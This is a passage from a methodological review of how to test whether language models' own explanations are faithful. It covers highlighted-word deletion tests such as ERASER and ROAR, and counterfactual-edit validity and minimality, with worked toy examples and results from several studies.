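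Some researchers have the model name the important words before it edits anything. In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues, a film review contains the phrase "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience". The model lists "dull", "predictable", "failed" and "engage", then replaces the first three. Because the model may change only words on its list, any mistake in the list affects the edit. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used a similar method to keep edits small, and its effect on validity varied greatly. Validity rose from 0% to over 70% for Mistral Small on arithmetic problems, but fell from 90% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B on the hypothetical decisions.

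Researchers must also decide whether to include the model's original answer in the conversation. Randl and colleagues referred to "your assessment", which makes sense only if the conversation contains one. In their baseline condition, Kalyvas and colleagues started a new conversation and told the model that the text "was classified as" negative, without saying that the model had classified it, so the prompt reads as a request to explain another classifier's decision. When they continued the original conversation, the edits flipped the label more often in most settings. The re-query still needs a conversation without this history, because Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that keeping it can greatly change the result.

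### Timing, examples and reasoning

For either kind of explanation, the researcher can ask for the answer and the explanation in one request or in two. Huang and colleagues used one request and tried both orders. ChatGPT classified 92 of 100 film reviews correctly when it gave no explanation, 88 when it answered first and then scored every word, and 85 when it scored the words first. When it had to name only the top words, it classified 83 correctly with the answer first and 80 with the explanation first.

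A model generates text in order, so an explanation that comes first can influence the answer. When the answer comes first, the explanation cannot have influenced it, but the longer instructions could have. A difference of four reviews in a hundred may also be due to chance. Huang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt effectively changes the model being explained, so they kept the full original prompt whenever they tested an altered review, although they didn't need the new explanation that came with each answer.

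Teofili and colleagues requested the answer, the scores and the counterfactual in one response. This takes only one call, but if the model writes the scores first, they can influence the counterfactual. Randl and colleagues used separate conversations to avoid this.

Teofili and colleagues also tried adding ten worked examples, each with scores and a counterfactual. The examples generally improved the measured quality of explanations from ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B, but made less difference for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Examples show the model what format to use and what sort of feature to treat as important, but the model may then treat that sort of feature as important where it isn't.

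Another of their prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. Many other studies prevent such reasoning by asking only for the label. Madsen and colleagues told models not to explain their edits, because the extra text takes time to generate and the study's tests could not check it. If the model reasons before answering, its answer may depend on a sentence in the reasoning as well as on words in the input, and neither a list of input words nor an edited input would show this.

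### Eliciting an explanation or prescribing a method

Teofili and colleagues specified what kind of explanation they wanted but deliberately did not specify how the model should find it. They regard a self-explanation as something the model produces on its own alongside its answer. They argue that prescribing a procedure would measure how well the model follows it, not how reliable the model's own explanations are. For example, a prompt might instruct the model to imagine deleting each word in turn and name the one whose deletion would change its answer. If the model names the wrong word, it may be unable to report what influenced it, or it may just have lost track of the steps. Naming the right word would still be little evidence about the explanations people get when they simply ask "why?"

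Defining the explanation is compatible with this argument. Without such a definition, it is hard to say that an answer is wrong. Mayne and colleagues, for example, told models how an edit would be measured but let them search for one themselves. Asking for the important words first is different, because it dictates the steps.

There is still a good case for prescribing the method. A loan applicant who wants to know what would change a decision has no reason to care whether the model found the edit unaided, as long as the model changes its decision when queried again with the edit. Madsen and colleagues also note that when an explanation fails, a different prompt might have produced a faithful one, so a study that never guides the model could underestimate what it can do. But a prescribed method can distort the result. Kalyvas and colleagues got more human-looking edits when they asked for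 the important words first, and they suggest that this partly reflects the structure of the prompt.

Prescribing a method is reasonable when a researcher wants the best explanation a model can give, but eliciting one is better for studying what ordinary users receive. Madsen and colleagues varied their prompts with ordinary users in mind, and they consider even one wording that produces unfaithful explanations a significant problem.

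### What each choice could distort

| Choice | Possible distortion |
|---|---|
| List of any length | A long list may include important words by luck |
| Fixed number of words | The model may have relied on more words, or fewer |
| Ranked list | The order may reflect sentiment instead of importance |
| Score for each word | The numbers may look precise without having a clear meaning |
| Redaction | The model may mask too much or alter the remaining text |
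| Named target label | The model may insert the label's name, or change nothing if it already gave that label |
| Unnamed target label | The model may choose the easiest of several labels |
| Any edit | A large rewrite may hide what mattered |
| Smallest edit | The edit may be too small, and depends on how one defines "smallest" |
| Original answer in the conversation | The edit may depend on the earlier exchange as well as the input |
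| Important words before the edit | The edit inherits mistakes in the list |
| Explanation before the answer | The explanation may change the answer |
| Explanation requested with the answer | The longer instructions may change the answer |
| Worked examples | The model may copy their pattern of explanation |
| Step-by-step reasoning | The answer may depend on the reasoning text as well as the input |

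## Checking highlighted words by removing them

Once a model has returned a usable list of words, a tester can delete either those words or everything else from the input and see whether the answer changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defines a score for each test. It is a benchmark, a shared set of tasks and measures for comparing methods, and contains seven datasets in which annotators marked the evidence for each label.

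### The two scores

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer y for the input x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency score = p(y | x) − p(y | r)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model's confidence in its answer drops a lot when those words are removed. It also has a low sufficiency score, meaning that confidence drops only slightly when the model is given just those words. Despite the score's name, a lower value means that the words are more sufficient.

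The invented classifier from earlier adds up word scores, with −2 each for "dull" and "tedious" and +1 for "lovely". Suppose it turns the total s into a probability of "negative" with the formula 1/(1 + e^s). The review "A dull, tedious film with lovely costumes" totals −3, so the probability is 0.95. Deleting "dull" lowers it to 0.73, so the comprehensiveness of "dull" is 0.22. Keeping only "dull" gives 0.88, so its sufficiency score is 0.07. The same sums for other highlights give:

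| Highlight | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| "dull", "tedious" | 0.68 | −0.03 |
| "dull", "tedious", "lovely" | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| "film" | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| "lovely" | −0.03 | 0.68 |

"Dull" does well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness, because "tedious" keeps the label negative when "dull" is removed. For "never" in "The film is never dull", the results should be reversed, because the word is necessary for a positive label but not sufficient. A tester who runs only one of the two tests would therefore accept one of these highlights and reject the other, although each identifies a word that is either sufficient or necessary for the label.

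Either score can fall below zero. For example, deleting "lovely" makes the classifier slightly more confident that the review is negative. DeYoung and colleagues point out that this would be odd if the word were the reason for the label.

Neither score penalises long highlights. A model that highlights the entire review gets a perfect sufficiency score of zero, so a fair comparison needs highlights of similar length. When a method scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues keep only the top-scoring words, matching the average number that annotators marked in that dataset.

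### Removing words in order

If an explanation ranks the words, a tester can remove them one by one and plot the probability after each removal. With a good ranking, the probability falls quickly when the most important words are removed first. In the reverse order, it should stay high until near the end. For the toy review, a correct ranking starts with "dull" and "tedious", puts the four neutral words next and ends with "lovely".

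| Words removed | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the ranking were random, the two curves would coincide on average, so the gap between them measures how informative the ranking is. DeYoung and colleagues reduce the curve to one number by removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and averaging the falls in probability. They calculate sufficiency the same way, but keep only those words instead of removing them. Many self-explanations are unranked lists, which give only one point on such a curve.

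DeYoung and colleagues also score randomly ordered words, a baseline needed to interpret the other scores. On film reviews, with a classifier built on BERT (an earlier, much smaller language model), LIME's ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.19 and a sufficiency score of 0.09, compared with 0.06 and 0.33 for random rankings. The classifier's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word, matched the human rationales better than LIME did but had a comprehensiveness of only 0.13.

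On articles about medical trials, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.006 with a weaker classifier, compared with −0.001 for random words. The classifier was poor at the task, and DeYoung and colleagues observe that the scores hardly separate good rankings from random ones for such models, so the small difference doesn't necessarily mean that LIME failed.

### Texts with holes

The main objection to these tests is that a text with missing words isn't like the texts the model normally receives. If the answer changes, the cause may be the lost evidence or the damage to the text. Hooker and colleagues raised this problem in 2019 and proposed ROAR, a procedure that removes the supposedly important features and then trains a new model on the damaged inputs. Since the new model has learned from such inputs, a fall in its accuracy is better evidence that the removed features carried information.

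ROAR also has drawbacks. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that ROAR can judge only a large set of explanations at once, not one highlight for one answer. It also tests a retrained model rather than the original, which is the one the user wanted to know about. Nobody outside the company that owns a closed model can retrain it, so outsiders can't use ROAR on it.

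Hase and colleagues also think the usual objection is too weak. They argue that, for a single trained model, it is clear that confidence fell because the tester replaced some words and this model responds to the replacement in this way. They think the real problem is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its training data. On inputs unlike any in that data, the model's response depends heavily on other things, such as the random numbers that training started from.

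They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a missing word. But the training data never included the mask token, so the model could not learn a sensible response to it. Each word's score is the difference between the model's output for that word and its output for the mask, and the output for the mask is largely a chance result of training.

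The method of removal makes a considerable difference. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on film reviews and on natural language inference, using ten random starting points for each. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random in five ways:

- deleting the words, so that the text became shorter
- replacing each word with a mask token
- stopping the model from attending to the words
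- replacing the words' internal representations with zeros
- averaging the model's output over words that another model suggested for the gaps

Each method removed the same words, so any difference in accuracy must have come from the method. Mask tokens and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. Deletion reduced it by up to 4.7 percentage points more than blocked attention, and zeros reduced it by up to 10.5 points more than mask tokens. Averaging over suggested words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

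Hase and colleagues then trained the model on such inputs too, by adding a copy of each training example with the same label but only 5–50% of its words, chosen at random. This reduced accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points, but improved accuracy on texts with words removed by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods.

The special training also made many explanations score worse. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best highlights from a random search had a comprehensiveness of 0.56 for the ordinary models and 0.32 for the specially trained ones. Hase and colleagues explain that when removing words leaves text that is unfamiliar to a model, it is easier to find words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. Some of the ordinary models' higher score therefore came from how easily unfamiliar text disrupted their predictions.

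The random search tried random sets of words, scored each with the same measure later used to evaluate the result, and kept the best. With the same number of passes through the model, typically 1,000, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A comprehensiveness of 0.2 is therefore hard to interpret on its own, because another highlight of the same length might reach 0.8.

### Replies for language models

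BERT classifiers learn one task from a narrow set of texts. Chat models have learned from much more varied writing, presumably including redacted documents, so gaps may confuse them less, but this isn't established. Testers have tried several ways to reduce the confusion.

Madsen and colleagues replaced the listed words with a visible redaction marker, because deleting them can leave ungrammatical text. Warning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 about redactions barely changed its accuracy. However, they tested the warning on complete texts, so the result doesn't show that the model treats the marker itself as neutral.

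They also allowed the answer "unknown". A model that must choose between "positive" and "negative" has to pick one even for an empty review. If it picks "negative" by default, it will still answer "negative" after all the evidence is removed, and an accurate highlight will look wrong. With "unknown" available, the highlight passes if the model can no longer classify the text once the highlighted words are removed. This requires only the model's answers, which is useful because many companies don't reveal the probabilities behind them.

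However, this test and comprehensiveness can rank highlights in opposite orders. In the toy review, "dull, tedious" has the best comprehensiveness, at 0.68, but would probably fail this test because "lovely" remains. Adding "lovely" to the highlight should make it pass, but lowers its comprehensiveness to 0.45.

A cautious model might also answer "unknown" just because the text contains many redaction markers. To check for this, a tester can redact the same number of randomly chosen words. If the model answers "unknown" equally often, the markers are the cause. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that faithfulness tests routinely alter inputs but rarely measure how sensitive the model is to small changes in general. Random removals also help fill this gap.

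Beating random words is an easy test, though. Many words in a review are ones like "with" and "the", so a model that listed any adjectives from the review would probably pass. A harder test would compare the model's words with random words of the same kind, or with words a person chose without seeing the model's answer.

Another option is to replace the evidence instead of removing it. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend a financial advisor for a client whose profile had 18 fields, such as age and income. To test a field, they swapped its value for a very different valid one, such as moving a client from the youngest age group to the oldest, so the altered profile still looked like any other. They avoided writing "unknown" in the field because missing information might itself affect the recommendation.

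In tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, blanking the field that the model ranked first changed the recommendation 53% of the time, while swapping it did so 62% of the time. The rates were 34% for blanking and 44% for swapping the second-ranked field, and 25% and 32% for the third. Both methods therefore put the three fields in the same order. The higher rates for swaps are unsurprising, since a swap also adds new evidence.

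Pawar and colleagues also tried swaps that kept most of the original meaning. In their other task, models rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Replacing a risky passage with another of the same type, such as one jailbreak attempt with another, still changed the rating about 31% of the time. This rate was almost the same whether the model had ranked that type of risk first, second or third. Any one-point shift counted as a change, so many of the changes seen in a removal test on such a scale may be due to sensitivity to wording.

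### Letting the model fill the gaps

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, avoid holes altogether by having the model write new inputs. They apply this to free-text explanations, in which a model gives its reasons in ordinary sentences. Their measure, SCSuff, works as follows:

1. The model answers the original input.
2. The model explains its answer.
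3. The model receives the explanation and writes other inputs that could have led to it.
4. The model answers each of these new inputs, using the original task prompt.
5. The tester compares these answers with the original one.

If the explanation contains enough information to account for the answer, the new inputs should get similar answers. If the answers differ, something the explanation left out must have mattered.

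SCSuff uses texts that the model itself considers likely, because whether an explanation is sufficient depends on the distribution of inputs. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, unless an explanation fixes the model's output completely, it can be sufficient for one distribution and insufficient for another. In the toy classifier, for example, a review containing "dull" will usually be negative if the other words are usually neutral, but usually positive if most reviews also contain "sublime", which scores +5. The ERASER score instead leaves the rest of the text empty.

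Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations are generally insufficient by this measure, and that larger or more accurate models do only slightly better, if at all. SCSuff agreed with tests that insert a known influence into the input, where those tests apply. The researchers could also predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal state, which suggests that one might detect poor explanations without running the whole procedure.

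The definition also applies easily to highlighted words. In fact, Nguyen and colleagues start with selected features, where the alternative inputs are those that share these features, and then extend the idea to free text. To check a highlight of "dull", one would ask the model to write reviews containing "dull" and then classify them. These reviews would be fluent, without the holes left by removing words.

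The finding does not carry over easily to highlights, because the experiments tested free-text explanations. Highlights may also pass the test too often. A model that has to write a film review around "dull" will probably add other complaints, such as "forgettable" or "far too long", and would then label the review negative even if "dull" had no effect on the label. The false highlight "dull" could therefore pass the test in the Voss case, where the director's name produced the negative label. The tester could require the model to write varied reviews, some of them favourable, but would then again be deciding which inputs are possible.

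### Tests of models' own highlights

In 2023, Huang and colleagues ran the deletion tests on ChatGPT with 100 sentences from film reviews. They compared the scores ChatGPT gave to words with those from LIME and from occlusion, which scores each word by how far the model's confidence falls when only that word is deleted. They had no access to ChatGPT's probabilities, so they asked it to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1 and used that instead.

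| Order of response | Source of word scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency score | Answers that flipped without the top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation first | ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Explanation first | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Explanation first | Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% |
| Answer first | ChatGPT | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |
| Answer first | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Answer first | Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |

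No method was best overall. Occlusion did best in the last column, but it chooses its top word by deleting words one at a time, which is almost the same as the test. ChatGPT's own scores did about as well as LIME's and took far less computation. Even after Huang and colleagues reduced LIME to an average of 183 altered copies per sentence, each LIME explanation took about 20 minutes.

The three methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered, which is strange if all of them were finding the words that ChatGPT relied on. The test results therefore may not show that ChatGPT explained itself as faithfully as the established methods did. Huang and colleagues suggest that the tests may not distinguish good explanations from bad ones, or that all three methods were mediocre and a much better explanation existed.

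Another of their measures supports the first suggestion. It correlates each word's importance with the model's confidence after that word is deleted. Occlusion defines importance by this change in confidence, so it should score very well, but its correlation was between −0.02 and 0. Deleting one word usually didn't change ChatGPT's stated confidence, so most words tied and Huang and colleagues had to order them at random. The main comparison also didn't include deleting randomly chosen words, so it is hard to say whether a comprehensiveness of 0.19 is good.

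In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) used four open models (Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B), so they could read the probabilities directly. The models classified the sentiment of short film reviews in English, Danish and Italian, and decided whether a news article contained evidence of a particular sign of forced labour, such as physical and sexual violence. Brandl and Eberle asked a model for the important words only when it had answered correctly.

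At first, the models returned about 80% of the words in a film review, while annotators had marked about 30%. Brandl and Eberle therefore capped each highlight at the number of words the annotators had marked. The models sometimes exceeded the cap, but their highlights came much closer in length to the annotators'.

Brandl and Eberle measured agreement with the annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On English reviews, three of the models scored 0.53–0.60 and Mixtral 0.32–0.35. Among the signs of forced labour, kappa was 0.24–0.44 for physical and sexual violence but only 0.06–0.16 for abuse of vulnerability. They suggest that violence is easier to recognise because it has clear keywords, such as "sexual", whereas abuse of vulnerability is less clearly defined. The models also classified violence correctly about 90% of the time, but abuse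 of vulnerability only 39–65%.

For comparison, Brandl and Eberle used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network from the answer and scores each input word's contribution. Its top words agreed with the annotators hardly more than chance would predict. But when the researchers masked the words from each source and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell, the fall was about the same for the models' highlights, the human rationales and the propagation method's top words. Explanations that agreed more with people were therefore not clearly more faithful.

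They also looked into why masking the propagated words often had little effect. The words that received the most credit were typically in the task instructions, such as the definition of the type of forced labour, rather than in the article. Highlights limited to words from the article miss this influence, as do tests that mask only the article.

Pawar and colleagues tested much newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning. They count each GPT-5.4 level as a separate model, which makes eight in total. Each model handled 100 invented client profiles and 100 invented prompts, and named the three factors that had influenced its answer most. The factors were fields in the profile or types of risk in the prompt, so the models chose from a fixed list instead of copying words from a text.

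For each factor, Pawar and colleagues measured how often the answer changed when they altered or removed it, and how often the answer stayed the same when they kept it and blanked or removed the others. They queried the model three times for each. In the advisor task, altering the first-named field changed the recommendation 73% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the second and 48% for the third, so the rankings contained information. But altering the most influential field that the model had not named changed the recommendation 70% of the time on average. In 58% of the responses, at least one unnamed field had more effect than the weakest of the three named ones.

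That last figure probably overstates the failure. With three queries, a field's measured effect can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and it depends heavily on chance. The comparison uses the highest of 15 unnamed fields and the lowest of three named ones, so chance tends to raise the first value and lower the second. The equivalent figure for the risk ratings was 26%, but each prompt had only three or four types of risk, so at most one was left unnamed if the model named three that were present.

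Models seem better at naming what matters in general than what mattered in a particular case. Across all the profiles, the fields that models named most often, such as financial goals and age, also had the most influence on average, with a correlation of 0.90. Within a single response, the correlation between the stated order of the three fields and their measured effects was only 0.35. A model could get the general pattern right just by knowing how people usually choose financial advisors. The general pattern was weaker for the risk ratings, where models named jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the rating.

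Reasoning made GPT-5.4 less likely to leave out a stronger field. In the survival test for the advisor task, it did so in 76% of responses without reasoning and 40% at the highest reasoning level. For risk ratings, the rate fell from 25% to 3%. Reasoning did not consistently improve the order of the named factors.

The objection about damaged inputs applies to the survival test itself, because it replaced 17 of the 18 fields in a profile with a marker for missing information. On the other hand, the models had some help that ordinary users don't give: instructions in the prompt to consider whether the answer would change if a factor were different, and whether that factor alone would determine it.

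## Checking an edit by asking the model again

A counterfactual explanation is easier to test than a highlight because the model supplies the altered input itself. The tester doesn't have to choose how to remove words, and the edited text has no holes in it. The explanation also makes a definite prediction, that the model will answer differently when it receives this text. The validity test checks that prediction in four steps:

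1. Put the original input x to the model with the task prompt, and record the answer.
2. Ask the model to edit x so that its answer would become a target answer y′.
3. Put the edited input x′ to the model in a new conversation, using the task prompt from step 1.
4. Compare the new answer with y′.

Over N inputs, validity is the share of edits that pass:

validity = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = y′ᵢ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the new answer matches the target and 0 otherwise. Kalyvas and colleagues instead count any change of answer as a pass. The two standards are equivalent when there are two labels, but theirs is easier to meet with three labels or numerical answers.

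### What happens when the earlier conversation stays in view

The request for an edit can suggest to the model what its second answer should be, as in the résumé test described earlier. The model may also simply repeat its first answer.

In experiments first published in February 2025, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues measured validity both ways, with a new conversation and with the earlier exchange left in view. They tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six tasks:

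- 70 hypothetical decisions about a person, such as whether to grant her a loan
- predicting from a census description whether someone earns over $50,000 a year
- labelling financial tweets as bearish, bullish or neutral
- labelling one-sentence film reviews as positive or negative
- school arithmetic problems, where the target was the model's first answer plus a random number from 1 to 10
- natural language inference with three labels

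In each cell below, the first figure is the validity (%) in a new conversation and the second is the validity with the earlier exchange in the model's context.

| Model | Decisions | Income | Tweets | Reviews | Arithmetic | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 / 9 | 6 / 19 | 65 / 35 | 42 / 32 | 4 / 17 | 61 / 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90 / 77 | 67 / 99 | 88 / 71 | 94 / 86 | 13 / 61 | 87 / 69 |
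| Mistral 7B | 86 / 73 | 68 / 99 | 82 / 94 | 84 / 82 | 6 / 52 | 58 / 86 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 84 / 90 | 53 / 99 | 82 / 100 | 98 / 99 | 0 / 86 | 84 / 98 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 / 50 | 0 / 0 | 86 / 97 | 98 / 100 | 2 / 21 | 91 / 91 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84 / 67 | 100 / 100 | 75 / 92 | 99 / 99 | 6 / 85 | 23 / 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 84 / 66 | 34 / 50 | 77 / 96 | 92 / 54 | 3 / 54 | 72 / 95 |

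In new conversations, the models often contradicted their own edits. Excluding arithmetic, the median of the 35 results is 82%, so a model typically failed to give the answer it had aimed for on about one edit in six. The results vary widely. On the income task, Gemma 2 27B never contradicted itself, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 94% of the time. Gemma 2 9B's score of 0% on that task means little, because it produced usable edits for only 0.2% of the inputs, probably a single edit.

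On arithmetic, every model missed the target at least 87% of the time. This probably reflects weak mental arithmetic more than poor self-knowledge, because the models had to hit an exact number without writing out any steps. To pass, a model must work out which change produces the target and then get that target when it solves the edited problem.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' figures don't support their statement that smaller models tended to produce valid edits more often than larger ones. The larger Llama did better than the smaller one on all six tasks, and the results for Mistral and Gemma were mixed. The distilled DeepSeek model, the only one trained to reason at length before answering, had no consistent advantage.

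Leaving the earlier exchange in view raised validity in 25 of the 42 comparisons, lowered it in 13 and made no difference in four. The largest rise was on arithmetic, where Mistral Small went from 0% to 86%. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues take such changes as a sign of flawed reasoning, since the extra information should be irrelevant. But the earlier exchange contains the target number, so the model may just have copied it. On the hypothetical decisions, validity fell for five of the seven models, as one would expect if they tended to repeat their first answer. Whatever the cause, a tester who kept the history would have badly overrated Mistral Small's arithmetic edits and underrated the DeepSeek model's edits to film reviews, where validity fell from 92% to 54%.

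### Measuring how close an edit is to the original

A model can pass the validity test by ignoring the input and writing a new one, so testers also measure how much the edit changed. The usual measure for text is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Researchers generally divide it by the length of the longer text. Deleting "never" from "The film is never dull" is one change in five words, or 20%.

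Edit distance doesn't account for meaning. "A boring, dreary movie with beautiful outfits" is a fair paraphrase of "A dull, tedious film with lovely costumes", but five of its seven words are different, so the distance is 71%. Embedding similarity is meant to deal with this. A separate model, called an encoder, turns each text into a list of numbers, and the tester compares the directions the two lists point in. Texts with similar meanings should score near 1.

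This measure can have the opposite fault, giving a high score to an edit that completely changes the verdict. A review and its reversal are about the same film and use many of the same words, so an encoder may well place them close together. Kalyvas and colleagues found that edits stayed semantically close to the originals in all their settings, even for large models whose edits usually reversed the label.

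For tables, Mayne and colleagues averaged the changes as fractions of each feature's range, a measure known as Gower's distance:

d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / Rⱼ

Here p is the number of features and Rⱼ is the range of feature j. A category such as occupation counts as 0 if it stays the same and 1 if it changes. Suppose a lender's model uses income (from £0 to £100,000), age (from 20 to 70) and years at the current address. Raising an applicant's income from £30,000 to £45,000 changes one of the three features by 15% of its range, so the distance is 0.05. Making the applicant ten years older instead would give a distance of 0.067.

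Average edit distances are hard to compare across models and prompts because Dehghanighobadi and colleagues report distance only for valid edits, so each average covers a different set of inputs. On the hypothetical decisions, Llama 3.3 70B's average fell from 30% to 11% when the model had to name the important words first, but its validity also fell sharply, so the second average covers only about half as many edits, perhaps the easier ones. Mistral Small has a distance of 0 on arithmetic because none of its edits was valid.

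Text length also affects the measured distance. The valid edits to film reviews had average distances of 42–80%, compared with 5–14% for four of the models on the income task. The reviews are single sentences, so replacing a couple of words changes a much larger share of the text than it would in a long description. The lower distances on the income task therefore don't necessarily mean that the models edited more carefully there.

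### Why a short distance is not minimality

Minimality compares an edit with the smallest edit that would have worked, which none of these measures does. If the lender's model approves anyone who earns at least £31,000, the edit to £45,000 is valid and has a distance of only 0.05. But raising the income by £1,000 would also have worked, at a distance of 0.0033, so the edit is 15 times as large as it needed to be. An applicant who believed they had to earn £45,000 might wait years before applying again.

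A tester can catch some edits that are larger than necessary by undoing parts of them, even though it's impossible to search every possible text for the smallest edit. In the earlier toy classifier, "dull" and "tedious" score −2 each, "lovely" +1, "superb" +2 and "sublime" +5. If a model replaces "dull" with "superb" and "tedious" with "sublime", the total rises from −3 to +8. Putting "tedious" back leaves a total of +1, which is still positive, so one replacement would have been enough.

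An edit that changes three words has six partial versions to test, each making only some of the changes, and an edit that changes ten words has 1,022. If any partial version changes the model's answer, the full edit was not minimal. Even if none does, the edit may not be minimal, because a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the text.

### What follows from a flip

Suppose that the validity test succeeds, and the model labels the original review negative and the edited one positive. The argument from this result has four premises:

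1. The model answers "negative" to x.
2. The model answers "positive" to x′.
3. The two prompts differ only in the edit.
4. The model would give the same answers again, so the difference is not due to chance.

These premises imply that the edit changed the answer. Testers usually leave the fourth premise unstated, but the argument needs it because many models choose their words partly at random. The third premise fails if the second prompt contains the earlier conversation.

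This is a causal conclusion about the model, and it holds whether or not the edit looks sensible to a person. But it applies only to the edit as a whole, and people easily read three further claims into it.

The edited words did not necessarily cause the first answer, as the swap of "lovely" for "sublime" in the toy review showed.

Another is that no smaller edit would have worked. The test compares two inputs and contains no information about the inputs between them.

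Passing the check also doesn't show that the model could identify its decision boundary. An edit that replaces every complaint in a review with praise will cross almost any sensible boundary. Similarly, an edit that raises the applicant's income to £1 million will probably pass even if the model couldn't identify the £31,000 threshold.

A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. If the model predicted one answer to x′ and then gave another, its prediction was wrong, unless the mismatch was due to chance. The reason may still be uninteresting, such as weak arithmetic.

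### Self-knowledge or competence at the task

The last of those gaps leads to a serious objection to the whole test. If an edit turns a bad review into a good one, any competent classifier will change its label. Making such an edit requires writing skill and knowledge of how people express approval, but no self-knowledge. Suppose a model with no self-knowledge would pass 95% of the time with such edits, and a model with perfect self-knowledge would always pass. A pass would then be hardly any evidence of self-knowledge.

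The film review results in the study by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues are consistent with this worry. Five of the seven models had validity of at least 92%, and their valid edits changed between 42% and 72% of the text on average. On the income task, no rewording makes it obvious that a description is of someone earning over $50,000, so a model has to predict how it will weigh age, education and occupation. Six of the seven models had validity of 68% or less on this task, although one of those results probably comes from a single edit. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

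The objection also affects the main finding of Kalyvas and colleagues. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and natural language inference. The correlation between model size and the share of edits that flipped the answer was 0.87, and that share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also made more of their changes inside the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, with a correlation of 0.78. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. But larger models are also generally better at classifying and rewriting reviews, and improvement in those skills alone would produce the same pattern.

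An edit is more informative when it flips the model's answer without changing the correct label. In the invented example, the model has learned to treat the name of the director Harlan Voss as a sign of a negative review. Replacing his name with another leaves a review that any reader would still call negative. If the model proposes this edit and then labels the edited review positive, competence at judging reviews can't explain the change. The model's proposed edit has identified a quirk in its own behavior, which is useful to the person debugging it.

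Inputs that the model misclassifies are informative for the same reason. Suppose a model labels a glowing review negative, and the tester asks for an edit that would make the label positive. The review is already positive by ordinary standards, so the model has to find what caused the error. A tester could therefore report validity separately for correct and incorrect answers.

### Controls

Even the Voss edit could flip the label for a bad reason, since some models change their answers after trivial alterations. A tester can check for this with random edits, replacing the same number of randomly chosen words with others of the same kind and recording how often the answer changes. If the model's own edits flip the answer 80% of the time, that is impressive when random edits flip it 5% of the time, but much less so when they flip it 60% of the time.

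Querying the model repeatedly with the edited text helps rule out chance as the reason its answer changed. Suppose a model labels an unedited review negative 70% of the time and positive 30% of the time. If it first answers "negative", a single query after the edit has a 30% chance of returning "positive" even if the edit did nothing. Five positive answers in a row would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues obtained their main results at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next word, so repeated runs should nearly always agree. They also ran the tests at temperature 0.5. Neither setting shows whether an equally small but arbitrary edit would have had the same effect.

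The most relevant control for testing self-knowledge is an edit written by another model. If Qwen's edits flip Llama's answers as often as Llama's own edits do, writing such edits evidently doesn't require access to Llama. The measures used by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues and by Kalyvas and colleagues don't include this comparison or one with random edits.

Other models can also classify the edited text. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) investigates which model should judge whether a label has flipped, the one that wrote the edit or a different one. Earlier work mostly used separate classifiers such as BERT, while more recent work often uses the same language model for both jobs, because it now classifies about as accurately. This matters if the aim is to check that the text has really changed its label, for instance when making training data. To test a self-explanation, the model that wrote the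 edit has to be one of the judges, because the explanation is about that model. But adding others helps to separate competence from self-knowledge:

| Answer of the model that wrote the edit | Answers of other models | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Change | The edit altered what the text means to any competent reader |
| Changes | Stay the same | The edit found something particular to this model |
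| Stays the same | Change | The model wrongly predicted its own answer, although the text did change |
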